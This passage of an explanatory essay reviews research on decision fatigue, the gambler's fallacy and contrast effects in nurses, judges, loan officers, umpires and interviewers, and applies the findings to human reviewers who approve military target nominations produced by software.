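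The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who once worked with Dang, accepts the result but doubts that it rescues the theory. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he points out that the resource was supposed to run low after a few minutes of resisting a biscuit. An effect that takes more than half an hour of hard work to produce looks like ordinary mental fatigue. According to the leading theories, fatigue reduces motivation, so tired people become less willing to make an effort, though they still can.

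On this second account, people become more reluctant to think hard the more they have already done so. *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution*, which reports four preregistered studies with 686 people, offers some support. After a very demanding task, participants were less cautious on the next one, meaning that they collected less evidence before answering. For a reviewer, this would mean looking at fewer images before clicking. The distinction matters in practice because a reviewer who has run out of a mental resource needs rest, whereas one who is only reluctant might still try hard on a case that seems to deserve it.

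### What a higher cost of thinking does to a reviewer

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, turned the cost account into a testable prediction with a model from economics called *rational inattention*. In the model, a person weighs the benefit of learning more about a case against the mental cost of doing so. The economists Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that the best strategy leads to choices that follow this rule:

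P(a) = p(a) × exp(u(a)/λ) / Σ p(b) × exp(u(b)/λ)

Here P(a) is the chance of choosing answer a in the present case, p(a) is the person's usual rate of choosing it, u(a) is its payoff in this case and λ is the cost of information. The sum runs over all available answers b. The choice depends almost entirely on the payoffs when λ is small, but when λ is very large the person gives each answer at their usual rate regardless of the case. Andersson and colleagues treat fatigue as a rise in λ.

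Suppose a reviewer usually approves 90 percent of nominations, and the next one is unsound. Let rejecting it be worth 1 and approving it 0. With λ at 0.25, approval has a weight of 0.9 and rejection a weight of 0.1 × e⁴, or 5.46, so the chance of approving it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 5.46), or about 14 percent. If fatigue doubles λ to 0.5, the weight of rejection falls to 0.1 × e², or 0.74, and the chance of approving it rises to 55 percent.

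This reviewer makes far fewer errors on sound nominations. If approving a sound one is worth 1 more than rejecting it, the chance of wrongly rejecting it rises only from 0.2 to 1.5 percent when thinking takes more effort. In a batch of 100 with 10 unsound nominations, the reviewer would on average approve 1.4 of the unsound ones when thinking takes less effort and 5.5 when it takes more, while the overall approval rate would rise from 91 to 94 percent. A supervisor could easily overlook that three-point change. In signal detection terms, the criterion rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and sensitivity drops from 3.9 to 2.1, so the added effort both increases the bias toward approval and makes the reviewer worse at telling sound nominations from unsound ones.

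The example understates the drift because it holds p, the usual approval rate, fixed at 0.9, while in the full model p depends on λ. If one nomination in ten is unsound and either kind of mistake carries a loss of 1, the best strategy once λ passes about 0.46 is to approve everything without looking, because the effort of checking outweighs the losses it would prevent.

However, only the ratio of payoff to cost matters. If the reviewer thinks rejecting the unsound nomination is worth 2 instead of 1, the chance of approving it at the higher cost returns to 14 percent. This suggests that tired reviewers will still carefully review nominations that look serious, such as a building beside a school, and will make most of their extra mistakes on those that look routine.

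### The Swedish telephone nurses

Andersson and colleagues tested the prediction on nurses at 1177, Sweden's medical advice line. For each call, a nurse asks questions and rates how soon the caller needs to be seen in person, from 0 (wait) to 4 (immediately). A typical shift lasts six to eight hours and includes 21 calls, a half-hour lunch and one or two shorter breaks.

The researchers first explored about 203,000 past judgments to find fair comparisons. They then fixed their hypotheses, exclusion rules and thresholds, and the journal accepted the plan in May 2024, before they had access to the new data, which covered about 231,000 calls and 174 nurses. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give their personal default, the rating that nurse most often gave to that type of complaint. They also expected tired nurses to give higher ratings, because sending a caller on is safe and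 avoids further questions.

One comparison used the early afternoon, when two shifts overlap. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four. Nurses on both shifts took callers from the same queue whenever they became free, so neither group got easier cases. The other comparison was between the five calls before a break and the five after it, during busy runs of calls.

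| Comparison | Prediction | Calls | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning shift against afternoon shift | Usual rating more often | 6,158 | Odds × 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Morning shift against afternoon shift | Higher urgency | 9,648 | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before a break against after it | Usual rating more often | 2,779 | Odds × 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
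| Before a break against after it | Higher urgency | 3,794 | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

A *Bayes factor* compares how likely the data are under two hypotheses. A factor of 22 means the data are 22 times more likely if fatigue has no effect than if it has an effect in the predicted direction.

These Bayes factors make the result look firmer than it is, because they depend on how large an effect is assumed under the rival hypothesis. For the comparison of shifts, Andersson and colleagues assumed that effects could be enormous, so that a change of ten points would be nothing unusual on a scale that runs from 0 to 4. Under that assumption, almost any small effect counts as evidence for no effect. The morning nurses gave slightly higher urgency ratings, and the interval for that difference barely includes zero. If the researchers had assumed effects of around d = 0.2 under the rival hypothesis,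 the size they designed the study to detect, the Bayes factor for this test would have been close to 1, favouring neither hypothesis.

The intervals, which are a better guide, make it unlikely that six extra hours of work raised urgency by more than d = 0.10, or raised the odds of the usual rating by more than 20 percent. A d of 0.10 is about a seventh of the effect in the newer Israeli parole data. So the study is still strong evidence against the idea that a normal working day strongly pushes people back to their usual answers.

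The researchers were hardly trying to debunk the idea, either, since two of the four had earlier reported decision fatigue in orthopaedic surgeons. The share of patients the surgeons scheduled for an operation fell from about 40 to 20 percent between the first and last patient of a half-day shift.

### Why so many other studies find an effect

Maier and colleagues screened 14,740 records and included 82 studies, 72 of them quantitative. Of the quantitative tests for decision fatigue, 45 percent found a significant effect. The figure should be about 5 percent if there were no effect and researchers reported every test. But counting significant results doesn't show whether they were caused by tired staff or by something else that changes over a day.

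Some of the reported fatigue effects probably come from flexible analysis. A researcher with a hospital's records can measure tiredness by time of day, hours since the shift began, cases since the shift began or cases since the last break. With two possible outcomes, that makes eight tests. Even if fatigue had no effect, at least one of eight independent tests would come out significant about one time in three. Few researchers in this field committed to a single test beforehand.

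Researchers have also been free to decide, after seeing the results, which answer was the easy one. Andersson and colleagues cite work in which doctors prescribed more opioids later in the working day, and other work in which they prescribed fewer painkillers on night shifts. Fatigue could explain both, since writing a prescription ends the visit quickly and not writing one saves the doctor from thinking about it.

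Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, did better by predicting in advance how prescribing of each drug would change. They expected Australian family doctors to prescribe more antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) as the day went on, and fewer statins and osteoporosis drugs. Prescribing of antibiotics, statins and osteoporosis drugs changed as expected, but there was no convincing evidence for opioids or benzodiazepines.

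Scheduling also makes it hard to isolate fatigue. The limbic's *Decision fatigue erodes doctors judgement at the end of the day* describes 33 American practices where doctors ordered breast cancer screening for 64 percent of eligible patients at 8 am, 49 percent at 11 am, 56 percent at noon and 48 percent at 5 pm. Fatigue with a midday rest could explain this pattern, but patients who come at five may also differ from those who come at eight, and a doctor who is running late may skip the subject of screening without being tired.

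The Swedish records show a similar pattern. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 15 percent of calls at around eight in the morning, 19 percent at six in the evening and 21 percent at midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this is more likely to be because different people call at different hours, partly because ordinary clinics close, than because of decision fatigue. They note that they could have presented it as decision fatigue in good faith.

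The best-known positive result on nurses is harder to explain away. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), a team led by the psychologist Julia Allan analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's advice line. The odds that a nurse would arrange for the caller to see somebody the same day rose by 5.5 percent with each call since the nurse's last break, and by 49 percent on average from just after one break to just before the next. Neither the time since the start of the shift nor the total number of calls made a significant difference.

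The Swedish shift comparison does not contradict this, because it measured hours at work, which had no effect in Scotland either. Only the comparison around breaks could conflict with it, and that was a weak test. A shift of 21 calls with two or three breaks leaves only five to seven calls between rests, so the five calls before a break may have come, on average, at most two calls further from the previous rest than the five calls after it. At the Scottish rate, two calls would raise the odds by 11 percent, or a d of 0.06. That is just outside the Swedish interval for urgency, so the two results may still disagree, but by much less than "49 percent" and "no evidence" suggest. The Scottish team also tested several measures of workload, and most people would have expected a different one to matter.

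In her review of the Swedish paper, printed in Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File*, Allan praises the design but doubts that a changing mix of patients can explain the whole literature. She sees no obvious reason why people who need an osteoporosis drug should come at particular hours. Hospital staff also wash their hands less as a shift goes on, though entering a ward is much the same at any time. These are fair points, and they suggest that something does change over a working day, but it could be boredom or hurry as easily as tiredness from deciding.

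Other results in health care are just as mixed. Smith (2021), in *Decision Fatigue*, summarises two years of records from one emergency department, where doctors' use of CT scans and specialist consultations did not appear to change over an eight-hour shift. Of the nine studies in *Does decision fatigue impact on surgical outcomes?*, six found a link, two found none and one found evidence both ways.

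### What the Swedish result leaves open

Andersson and colleagues measured which ratings the nurses gave, not whether the ratings were right. A nurse who confused urgent and minor complaints more often by mid-afternoon, but erred equally in both directions, could have had the same average rating as before. The study therefore mainly tests for a shift in the criterion and could miss a fall in sensitivity, including the decline in noticing rare signals that psychologists find during long watches.

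No one asked the nurses how tired they were, either. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours, but they had usually had lunch and perhaps another break. The shift comparison left out night shifts, which last about ten hours. The data therefore provide little evidence about how a targeting officer would decide in the fourteenth hour of an offensive after a bad night's sleep.

The nurses' work also gave them less reason to answer out of habit. In the comparison of shifts, they gave their usual rating only about half the time, and a live caller kept supplying new information whether or not they asked for it. A reviewer who approves nine nominations in ten has a much stronger habit, and must make the effort to open another image or report to learn more. Software may also matter, because the Swedish nurses had a support system that guided them through the symptoms, and Allan suggested that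 such systems make deciding easier and leave less room for answers to vary. Scottish nurses use similar software, though, so it can't by itself explain why the two studies differ.

In *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue*, 19 doctors described what wears them down. They often found many small decisions, such as whether a patient may have a sip of water, more draining than a few big ones. The nurse studies did not test this possibility. People are poor judges of their own fatigue, as the parole board members showed, but confirming machine labels resembles these small decisions more than a 20-minute hearing or a seven-minute call does.

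### Which answer is the default

In the health studies, as in the parole study, tired staff supposedly moved toward whichever answer was easier in that job. That meant more antibiotic prescriptions and referrals, but fewer screening tests and operations.

In the rational-inattention model, the direction in which reviewers are pushed depends on how often they usually approve. The table compares the reviewer who approves 90 percent of nominations with one who uses a much worse system and approves 30 percent, with the same payoffs as before.

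| Usual approval rate | Cost of information (λ) | Unsound nominations wrongly approved | Sound nominations wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 55% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 5% | 24% |

Fatigue mostly makes the unit miss real targets with the poorer system and approve unsound nominations with the better one, so a more accurate system can produce a more dangerous habit. Officers reported that Lavender was wrong in one case in ten, and at that rate even someone who checked its output honestly would usually approve.

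A default can be set by someone else as well as by habit. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) describes German car buyers who had no usual answer to most questions about an Audi's fittings. After many complex choices, they became more likely to accept the option the company had preselected. Similarly, a screen that highlights the "approve" button may make a reviewer who has no settled habit yet more likely to approve after many decisions.

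The example can also account for effort. If rejecting a nomination means filling in a form, and this reduces the reviewer's payoff by 0.3, then rejecting an unsound nomination is worth only 0.7 to the reviewer. At the higher cost of information, the chance of a wrongful approval rises from 55 to 69 percent. Requiring a written reason for each approval would lower that chance.

Referring or postponing a case may be safer for the person deciding than approving or rejecting it. The Scottish nurses became more likely to pass callers on to someone else, and the parole judges put off many of the requests they did not grant. If a targeting screen lets reviewers refer a nomination to a senior officer or ask for another drone pass, tired reviewers may use those options more and approve less. The senior officer would then have more referrals to review late in the day.

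## Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires who reverse their last decision

Fatigue and habit would change a reviewer's decisions gradually, over hours, but another effect could operate from one case to the next. A reviewer who has just approved a nomination may expect the next one to be worse, and so reject it on slightly thinner evidence. This would produce *negative autocorrelation*, a tendency for each decision to be the opposite of the one before it. The main evidence for this tendency comes from *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016), a study of American asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires.

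### How an expectation tips a close call

The *gambler's fallacy* is the belief that a random event becomes less likely because it has just happened. People often think that a coin is more likely to produce HTHTH than HHHHT, although the two sequences are equally likely. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) cites an experiment in which people showed the fallacy even though betting that a streak would continue paid more than betting that it would end.

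In 2002 the economist Matthew Rabin modelled the error as imagining that cases are drawn from a small urn without replacement, so each sound case leaves fewer sound ones for later. Chen and colleagues added a decision to this model, in which the decider combines the expectation from the urn with the evidence in the present case.

Suppose that 60 percent of nominations are sound, and that a reviewer imagines every set of ten contains exactly six sound ones. The next nomination is a close call, with image evidence that is 1.4 times as likely if the nomination is unsound as if it is sound. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer should divide the odds that it is sound by 1.4. With no earlier case in mind, the odds fall from 1.5 to 1.07, or a 52 percent chance, and the reviewer approves it. After an approval, the reviewer believes that only five of the remaining nine are sound, and the same evidence leads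 to a rejection.

| Cases just decided | Sound cases left in the urn | Expected share sound | Chance this case is sound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 60% | 52% | Approve |
| One approval | 5 of 9 | 56% | 47% | Reject |
| Two approvals | 4 of 8 | 50% | 42% | Reject |
| One rejection | 6 of 9 | 67% | 59% | Approve |

A reviewer who understood chance would use the top row every time. The error matters only in close calls, though. If the evidence were ten times as likely with an unsound nomination as with a sound one, the reviewer would reject the nomination in every row.

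### Asylum judges

American immigration judges decide whether people who fear persecution at home may stay in the country. Chen and colleagues analysed 150,357 of these decisions, made by 357 judges in 45 courts between 1985 and 2013. Each court assigned cases to its judges at random, and the judges heard them in the order they were filed. Hearings usually took several hours, so a judge decided about two asylum cases a day. The judges granted asylum in 29 percent of cases.

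The basic regression was the same in all three settings:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + controls + error

Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, so β₁ is the change in the chance of approval when the previous decision was an approval. If cases come in random order and only their merits count, β₁ should be zero. The controls for the judges included the number of grants in the judge's own last five cases and in the last five decided by colleagues in the same court, the applicant's nationality and the time of day.

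Across all decisions, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. The gap grew as the researchers narrowed the sample. It rose to 1.1 points when they left out judges who granted nearly all or nearly none of a given type of case, and to 1.6 when they also kept only pairs of cases from the same day. It reached 3.3 points when both applicants had also come to court in the same way, either by applying themselves or after the government had begun deporting them.

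The 3.3 points that people usually quote therefore come from about a sixth of the decisions. The theory predicts a larger effect in each of these narrower groups, but other ways of narrowing the sample would have been just as easy to defend. The evidence that cases came in random order is more reassuring. Chen and colleagues checked whether weaker applications tended to follow a grant, and found that the next application looked very slightly stronger.

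An average effect can be hard to picture, so the researchers converted β₁ into the share of decisions that would have gone the other way without it:

share reversed = −2β₁ × a(1 − a)

where a is the overall approval rate. For the 3.3-point effect, this gives 1.6 percent of decisions, or about one in 60.

### Loan officers

The data on lending came from an experiment that Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper ran in India to study loan officers' pay. They recruited 188 loan officers from commercial banks and gave them real small-business loan applications that banks had already processed. In each session an officer read six files in random order and approved or rejected each one. The experimenters knew which loans the borrowers had repaid, so they could check each decision, and officers got 64 percent right.

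The experimenters paid the officers under one of three schemes. The "flat" scheme paid 20 rupees for every approved loan, good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. A stronger scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a good loan, 10 for any rejection and nothing for approving a bad loan. The strongest paid 50 for approving a good loan and took away 100 for approving a bad one.

Under flat pay, officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one, so the order of the files reversed 2.6 percent of their decisions. Among "moderate" officers, who approved between 30 and 70 percent of loans in their other sessions, the effect was 23 points and 9 percent of decisions were reversed. The 23-point estimate is the largest in the study and one of the least certain. Judging by the paper's sample sizes, it rests on fewer than 300 decisions, and its 95 percent interval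 runs from about 10 to 35 points.

Most sessions in the experiment contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so after a good loan, the next one was less likely to be good. An officer who had worked this out would have been right to alternate. But the experimenters told officers that the files came at random from a large pool, and officers with more money at stake, who had more reason to exploit the pattern, alternated less. The effect under flat pay also hardly changed when Chen and colleagues controlled for whether the current loan was good.

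### Umpires

In baseball, when a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire must call it a "strike" if it crossed the strike zone and a "ball" if it did not. The strike zone is the area over home plate roughly between the batter's knees and chest. Pitchers don't throw at random, but the researchers could compare calls on pitches that crossed the plate in the same place, because cameras in every major-league stadium record each pitch's path to within about a centimetre. The study covered about 1.5 million calls by 127 umpires from 2008 to 2012.

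Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their last call had been a strike, and 1.5 points less likely if the two pitches were consecutive. By the same formula, the 1.5-point effect reversed about 0.6 percent of calls. Pitchers were slightly more likely to throw a strike after a called strike, so the pitches alone would have made another strike call more likely.

The umpire data also provide the clearest test of the prediction about close calls. The effect was 3.5 percentage points for pitches within an inch and a half of the strike zone's edge and 0.2 for obvious pitches.

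### What made it stronger or weaker

The effect was larger when the previous case resembled the present one. Judges who had just granted asylum were about 2 percentage points less likely to grant it to the next applicant if the two applicants came from different countries, and 6 points less likely if they came from the same country. The effect was also larger for both judges and umpires when decisions were close together in time. Streaks also increased the effect, as the table of imagined nominations would suggest. Judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants than after two denials.

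The effect was nearly 5 points among judges with less than eight years in the job and under 2 points among the others, and it shrank as individual judges gained experience. Chen and colleagues point out that experienced judges may believe in the gambler's fallacy as firmly as anyone, but read the evidence better or trust their reading more, so the fallacy affects their decisions less.

Paying loan officers for accuracy eliminated the effect in the group as a whole and cut it from 23 points to about 5 among the moderate ones. The flat scheme had rewarded officers for approving loans, whether or not those loans should have been approved. A headquarters creates much the same incentive if it counts the targets its staff approve but never checks how many should have been rejected.

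Time may be the most important of these factors for target review. Loan officers spent an average of three and a half minutes on each file, and those who took longer reversed themselves less. On the paper's estimates, the effect would be about 2 points at three and a half minutes and 13 points at one minute. Extrapolating to 45 seconds, the pace one American targeting officer described, gives 15 points. This extrapolation is unreliable because the loan officers chose how long to look, and those who hurried may have been careless in other ways.

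Baseball offers weaker support for the idea that haste makes this bias worse. *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?* (Etan Green and David Daniels, 2014) isolates the 2 percent of calls that an umpire must make instantly because a runner may be about to move. Time pressure made umpires even more reluctant to call the third strike, which puts the batter out. But in those situations a strike on the previous pitch had no visible effect, with or without the pressure.

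### Other reasons to alternate

People might alternate for reasons other than the gambler's fallacy. A judge with a private quota of grants, for example, would become stricter after using some of it up. None of the three groups had an official quota, but Chen and colleagues wanted to rule out a self-imposed one. Under a quota, only the number of recent approvals should matter, not their order. So they took people who had approved just one of their last two cases, and compared those who had approved the most recent case with those who had approved the one before it. The table shows the change in the chance of approval, in percentage points, compared with people who had refused both. For umpires, a strike counts as an approval.

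| | Approved both | Approved only the latest | Approved only the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | −5.5 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Loan officers | −7.5 | −3.2 | −6.9 |
| Umpires | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

The asylum judges and umpires reacted mainly to their latest decision, which a quota can't explain unless they forget everything earlier. The loan officers reacted more to the case before last, although this difference disappeared among the moderate officers. A quota, or a suspicion that the sessions were balanced, remains a possible explanation for the loan officers' behavior. The Israeli parole judges are also puzzling, since those who had granted a larger share of the day's requests were more likely to grant the next one.

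Learning is an unlikely explanation for the reversals, for a similar reason. People who are still working out how strict to be might become stricter after approving too many cases. But the rules define the strike zone, and most of these judges, loan officers and umpires had years of practice, so one more case should have taught them little.

The effect among umpires was 1.8 points after a correct call and 0.7 after an incorrect one. If umpires were trying to make up for harsh calls, they should have reversed themselves most after a doubtful or mistaken strike. Loan officers had nobody to make amends to, because their decisions affected no real borrower.

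Deciders may also understand chance but reverse themselves because they worry that a boss or a crowd will see a streak as bias. The loan officers had no such reason to alternate, because the experimenters told the banks only the officers' overall accuracy, not the order of their decisions. This explanation is harder to rule out for judges and umpires. The umpires' bias was about 18 percent larger in front of the biggest crowds, though that difference could be chance. A reviewer whose commander watches the approval figures might feel the same pressure.

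Chen and colleagues found that the previous decision mattered but the measured quality of the previous case did not. Their measures of quality were rough, so they could not rule out a contrast effect from a strong previous case.

### Umpires, exams and old juries

Green and Daniels, working separately with about a million calls from 2009 to 2011, also found that umpires avoid calling two strikes in a row. On a pitch that an umpire would normally call a strike half the time, a strike on the previous pitch cut the chance by 17 percentage points. This estimate is much bigger than the one from Chen and colleagues, which may be partly because Chen and colleagues adjusted more fully for the count of balls and strikes.

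Green and Daniels also found that a previous *ball* made almost no difference, which the gambler's fallacy does not fully explain. In the urn model, removing a strike changes the remaining mix more than removing a ball, because strikes are rarer. But with three strikes in ten calls, the model still predicts a shift after a ball about 40 percent as large as the shift after a strike, so something else, perhaps a dislike of hurting the same batter twice, is probably involved too.

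Etan Green and David Daniels later took a kinder view of umpires. *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes their conclusion that the way umpires combine expectations and evidence "approximates Bayes rule". Green told Knowledge at Wharton that this makes umpires more accurate but also makes the strike zone change with the count. This is a good defence of adjusting to the count, but a weaker one of leaning against the previous call, because pitchers tend to follow a called strike with another strike, and a well-informed umpire would therefore lean towards calling a second one.

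Bergonzoli, Bieri and colleagues (2024) found no reversal in *Hungry Professors?*, a study of more than 14,000 oral exams at the law school in Lausanne, where the administration scheduled students in an effectively random order. Good grades tended to follow good grades. The link was weak once the researchers controlled for the student, professor, course and date: a full extra point on the previous three grades (on a scale from 1 to 6) went with 0.05 points more on the next. They warn against generalising from Chen and colleagues, and their result at least shows that the bias does not appear wherever people judge in sequence. But a professor in a generous mood for an afternoon will also produce runs of good grades, and these could hide a small tendency to reverse.

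Juries in eighteenth-century London tended to repeat their last verdict. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *Path dependency in jury decision making*, studied 27,000 verdicts at the Old Bailey, the city's main criminal court, where one jury would hear about 42 trials. A guilty verdict raised the chance of another by 6.7 to 14.1 percent, and the effect was strongest when consecutive cases were similar. Similar cases had made the asylum judges alternate instead. The juries decided as groups and may have wanted their verdicts to look consistent, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference. It would be rash to assume that a targeting cell would tend either to repeat or to reverse its last decision.

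### Is it a belief or a habit of answering?

In *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025) tested whether the fallacy comes from misjudging the odds. They showed 750 people random sequences of coloured balls. Those who had to name the next colour showed the fallacy, while those who gave a probability for it did not. The researchers concluded that the error arises when people choose an answer, not when they estimate chances. If reviewers reverse themselves for the same reason, an easy remedy would be to have them rate each nomination on a scale instead of clicking yes or no.

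The remedy now looks doubtful, because van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reanalyzed the same data and found the fallacy in the probabilities too, growing as streaks got longer. *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, another reanalysis, reached the same conclusion. Showing cases together may be a better remedy. *Mislearning from Censored Data* cites an experiment by Greg Barron and Stephen Leider in which people who saw outcomes one at a time fell for the fallacy more than people who saw the whole past sequence at once.

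### Reversals in a batch of nominations

Target review has several of the features that made the bias stronger. Nominations may come seconds apart, closely resemble one another and get little time each. If reviewers behaved like the judges and umpires, each approval would make them more suspicious of the next nomination. A reviewer who had approved twelve trucks in a row might look harder at the thirteenth, so the gambler's fallacy would work against a steady drift toward approval.

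But the extra suspicion would have nothing to do with the thirteenth truck, and the opposite error is more dangerous. Just after rejecting a nomination, the reviewer would expect the next one to be sound, and so would be most likely to approve an unsound nomination when it came right after another unsound one. Unsound nominations are also likely to come one after another, because software that mistakes one farm vehicle for a launcher will probably make the same mistake about the one parked beside it.

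Near-universal approval would make such reversals rarer, because a(1 − a) is largest when the approval rate is 50 percent. With the judges' 3.3-point effect, a reviewer who approved half of all nominations would reverse about 16 decisions in 1,000, compared with 6 at an approval rate of 90 percent and 2 at 97 percent. Even these figures may be too high, because a reviewer who accepts almost every nomination has few close decisions that the previous one could change, and β₁ was close to zero among asylum judges who nearly always gave the same answer.

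For the reviewer who approves 90 percent, the few remaining reversals would affect a larger share of the decisions that follow a rejection. Suppose the nominations come in random order. Of 1,000 nominations, about 900 follow an approval and 100 follow a rejection. Three of the six reversals would be extra rejections among the 900, and three would be extra approvals among the 100. The chance of a rejection would hardly change after an approval, but it would fall from 10 percent to 7 percent just after a rejection. The overall approval rate would stay at 90 percent.

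## How the cases just seen change the standard applied to the next

The gambler's fallacy changes what a reviewer expects before the next nomination appears. Contrast and assimilation change how the reviewer judges the nomination once it is on the screen. Contrast shifts the judgment away from the previous case, and assimilation shifts it toward that case. Vision researchers call assimilation between images *serial dependence*.

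In *narrow bracketing*, a reviewer expects each day's cases to have the usual mix of outcomes, and so becomes stricter after approving more than the usual share so far that day.

Contrast and narrow bracketing both make an approval less likely after another approval, so counting how often decisions alternate can't distinguish between them. The table shows what would distinguish them.

| Process | What the reviewer reacts to | Effect of a strong previous case | Telltale pattern |
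|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Quality of the previous case | Stricter | Quality matters even when the previous decision is held constant, and the effect fades after a break |
| Narrow bracketing | Share approved so far in the batch | Stricter only if that share is above the usual one | The order of the earlier cases makes no difference, and a new batch starts afresh |
| Assimilation | The previous case, or the answer given to it | More lenient | The pull is strongest between moderately similar cases and fades within seconds |

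### Interviews for grants and consulting jobs

The most detailed evidence for contrast comes from a German programme that awards government-funded grants to university students. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2021), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, analysed about 29,000 of its interviews. The 2025 journal version added about 8,000 job interviews at a consulting company.

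About 48 candidates attend each of the programme's weekend workshops, where every evaluator interviews 12 of them for 35 minutes each. A fixed timetable matches candidates' numbers to evaluators' numbers, so the order in which an evaluator sees candidates is close to random. Two other evaluators rate each candidate independently, one in a second interview and one in a group discussion, and the researchers used those two ratings to measure the candidate's quality. There was no quota. The researchers registered their main analyses before they saw the data.

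Candidates got lower ratings when their evaluator's other candidates were better. If the previous candidate was one standard deviation better, the next rating fell by about 10 percent of a standard deviation. The same improvement in any other candidate lowered it by 2 to 5 percent, so the previous candidate mattered about three times as much as the average other one. Candidates who came later also had some influence, because evaluators settled their ratings after meeting everyone. That part of the result could reflect an unofficial target for the number of good ratings, but a target can't explain why the previous candidate mattered more than the others.

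A rating of eight or more out of ten counts as a vote to admit. Evaluators voted yes 37 percent of the time, but were about 6 percentage points less likely to do so if they had just voted yes to someone else. At the consulting company, interviewers recommended 31 percent of candidates, and the chance fell by 13 points if they had just recommended someone else. The "up to 40%" in Radbruch and Schiprowski's abstract is this 13-point fall expressed as a share of the average rate. By the formula Chen and colleagues used for asylum judges, the previous vote reversed about 2.7 percent of grant votes and 5.6 percent of hiring recommendations, compared with 1.6 percent of asylum decisions.

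The effect was probably larger at the consulting company because interviewers there saw only three candidates a day. In the grant programme, the effect was about 10 points in an evaluator's second and third interviews but only 3 points in the last three of the weekend. If the same happens in target review, contrast with the previous nomination will be strongest at the start of a batch and may be slight by the fiftieth case. An hour's gap between interviews roughly halved the effect, and a night's sleep removed it. Years of interviewing did not reduce it, although experience had helped the asylum judges.

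Having several evaluators did not solve the problem either. Each candidate's result depended on three independent ratings, two of which usually came after the evaluator had interviewed someone else. Each extra yes vote for one of those two earlier candidates lowered the current candidate's chance of a grant by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 25 percent.

### A benchmark made from memory

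Radbruch and Schiprowski explain the effect with a model by the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer. In simplified form, the evaluator judges a candidate's value as

V = q + σ × (q − n)

where q is the candidate's quality as the evaluator sees it, n is a benchmark and σ is how much attention the gap between them attracts. The benchmark is an average of the candidates the evaluator remembers:

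n = (S₁q₁ + S₂q₂ + …) / (S₁ + S₂ + …)

The quality of each earlier candidate (q₁, q₂ and so on) counts in proportion to S, the similarity between that candidate's interview and the present one. Similarity includes closeness in time as well as features such as sex and field of study, so the previous candidate usually gets the most weight. That weight shrinks as the list of remembered candidates grows, which would explain why the effect faded over the weekend.

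Because the weights are shares of a total, each added memory reduces the weight of the others. The number of minutes since an interview should therefore matter less than whether another interview came in between. Among interviews that had ended equally long ago, the earlier vote had more influence when no other interview had come in between. Relative similarity also mattered. The effect was about 8 points when the previous candidate resembled the current one more than the candidate before that did, and about 2 points when the previous candidate was the less similar of the two.

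The gambler's fallacy fits these results less well. Two yes votes in a row had no more influence than one, whereas a streak had made asylum judges stricter. The previous candidate's measured quality also mattered after the researchers controlled for the vote. In the hiring data, a candidate with strong analytical skills lowered the next candidate's analytical score more than the score for teamwork and leadership. A more elaborate version of the fallacy, with separate expectations for each skill, could explain some of this. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the previous decision mattered and measured quality did not, so the two studies may have detected different errors.

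In the 2021 version, Radbruch and Schiprowski used the fitted model to estimate what would happen if evaluators compared every candidate with an objective standard. About 15 percent of candidates would get a different rating, and 8 percent of evaluators would rank a different candidate first.

In early 2023, to reduce the effect, the grant programme's organisers began explaining contrast effects and ways to resist them to evaluators before each workshop. The effect did not measurably shrink, and the estimates rule out a reduction of half or more. The researchers tested other changes only in simulations. Keeping similar candidates apart in the timetable would cut the effect by about 40 percent. Halving its influence on final decisions by adding interviews would require about ten per candidate instead of three. The researchers also suggest flagging any rating that followed a very strong or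 very weak candidate and decided the outcome, so that the committee can discuss it again.

### Contrast in speed dating and the stock market

Contrast also appears when people judge dates rather than applicants. In a speed-dating experiment, Bhargava and Fisman found that people judged each partner against the one they had just met. In another study, *The impact of emotions on romantic judgments* (2019), speed daters who felt happier or more excited after one conversation were less attracted to the next person.

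In *A Tough Act to Follow*, Hartzmark and Shue (2017) looked for the same effect in share prices. When a company reports its quarterly profits, investors compare the figure with analysts' forecasts. Companies usually set the reporting date weeks ahead, so whether one reports the day after good or bad news from others is largely chance. Hartzmark and Shue compared days after the best tenth of surprises from large companies with days after the worst tenth. For the same news, a company's return was 0.53 percentage points lower after the best surprises than after the worst. Surprises from two or three days earlier had no significant effect. The distortion disappeared over the next 50 trading days, as would be expected if investors had made a mistake.

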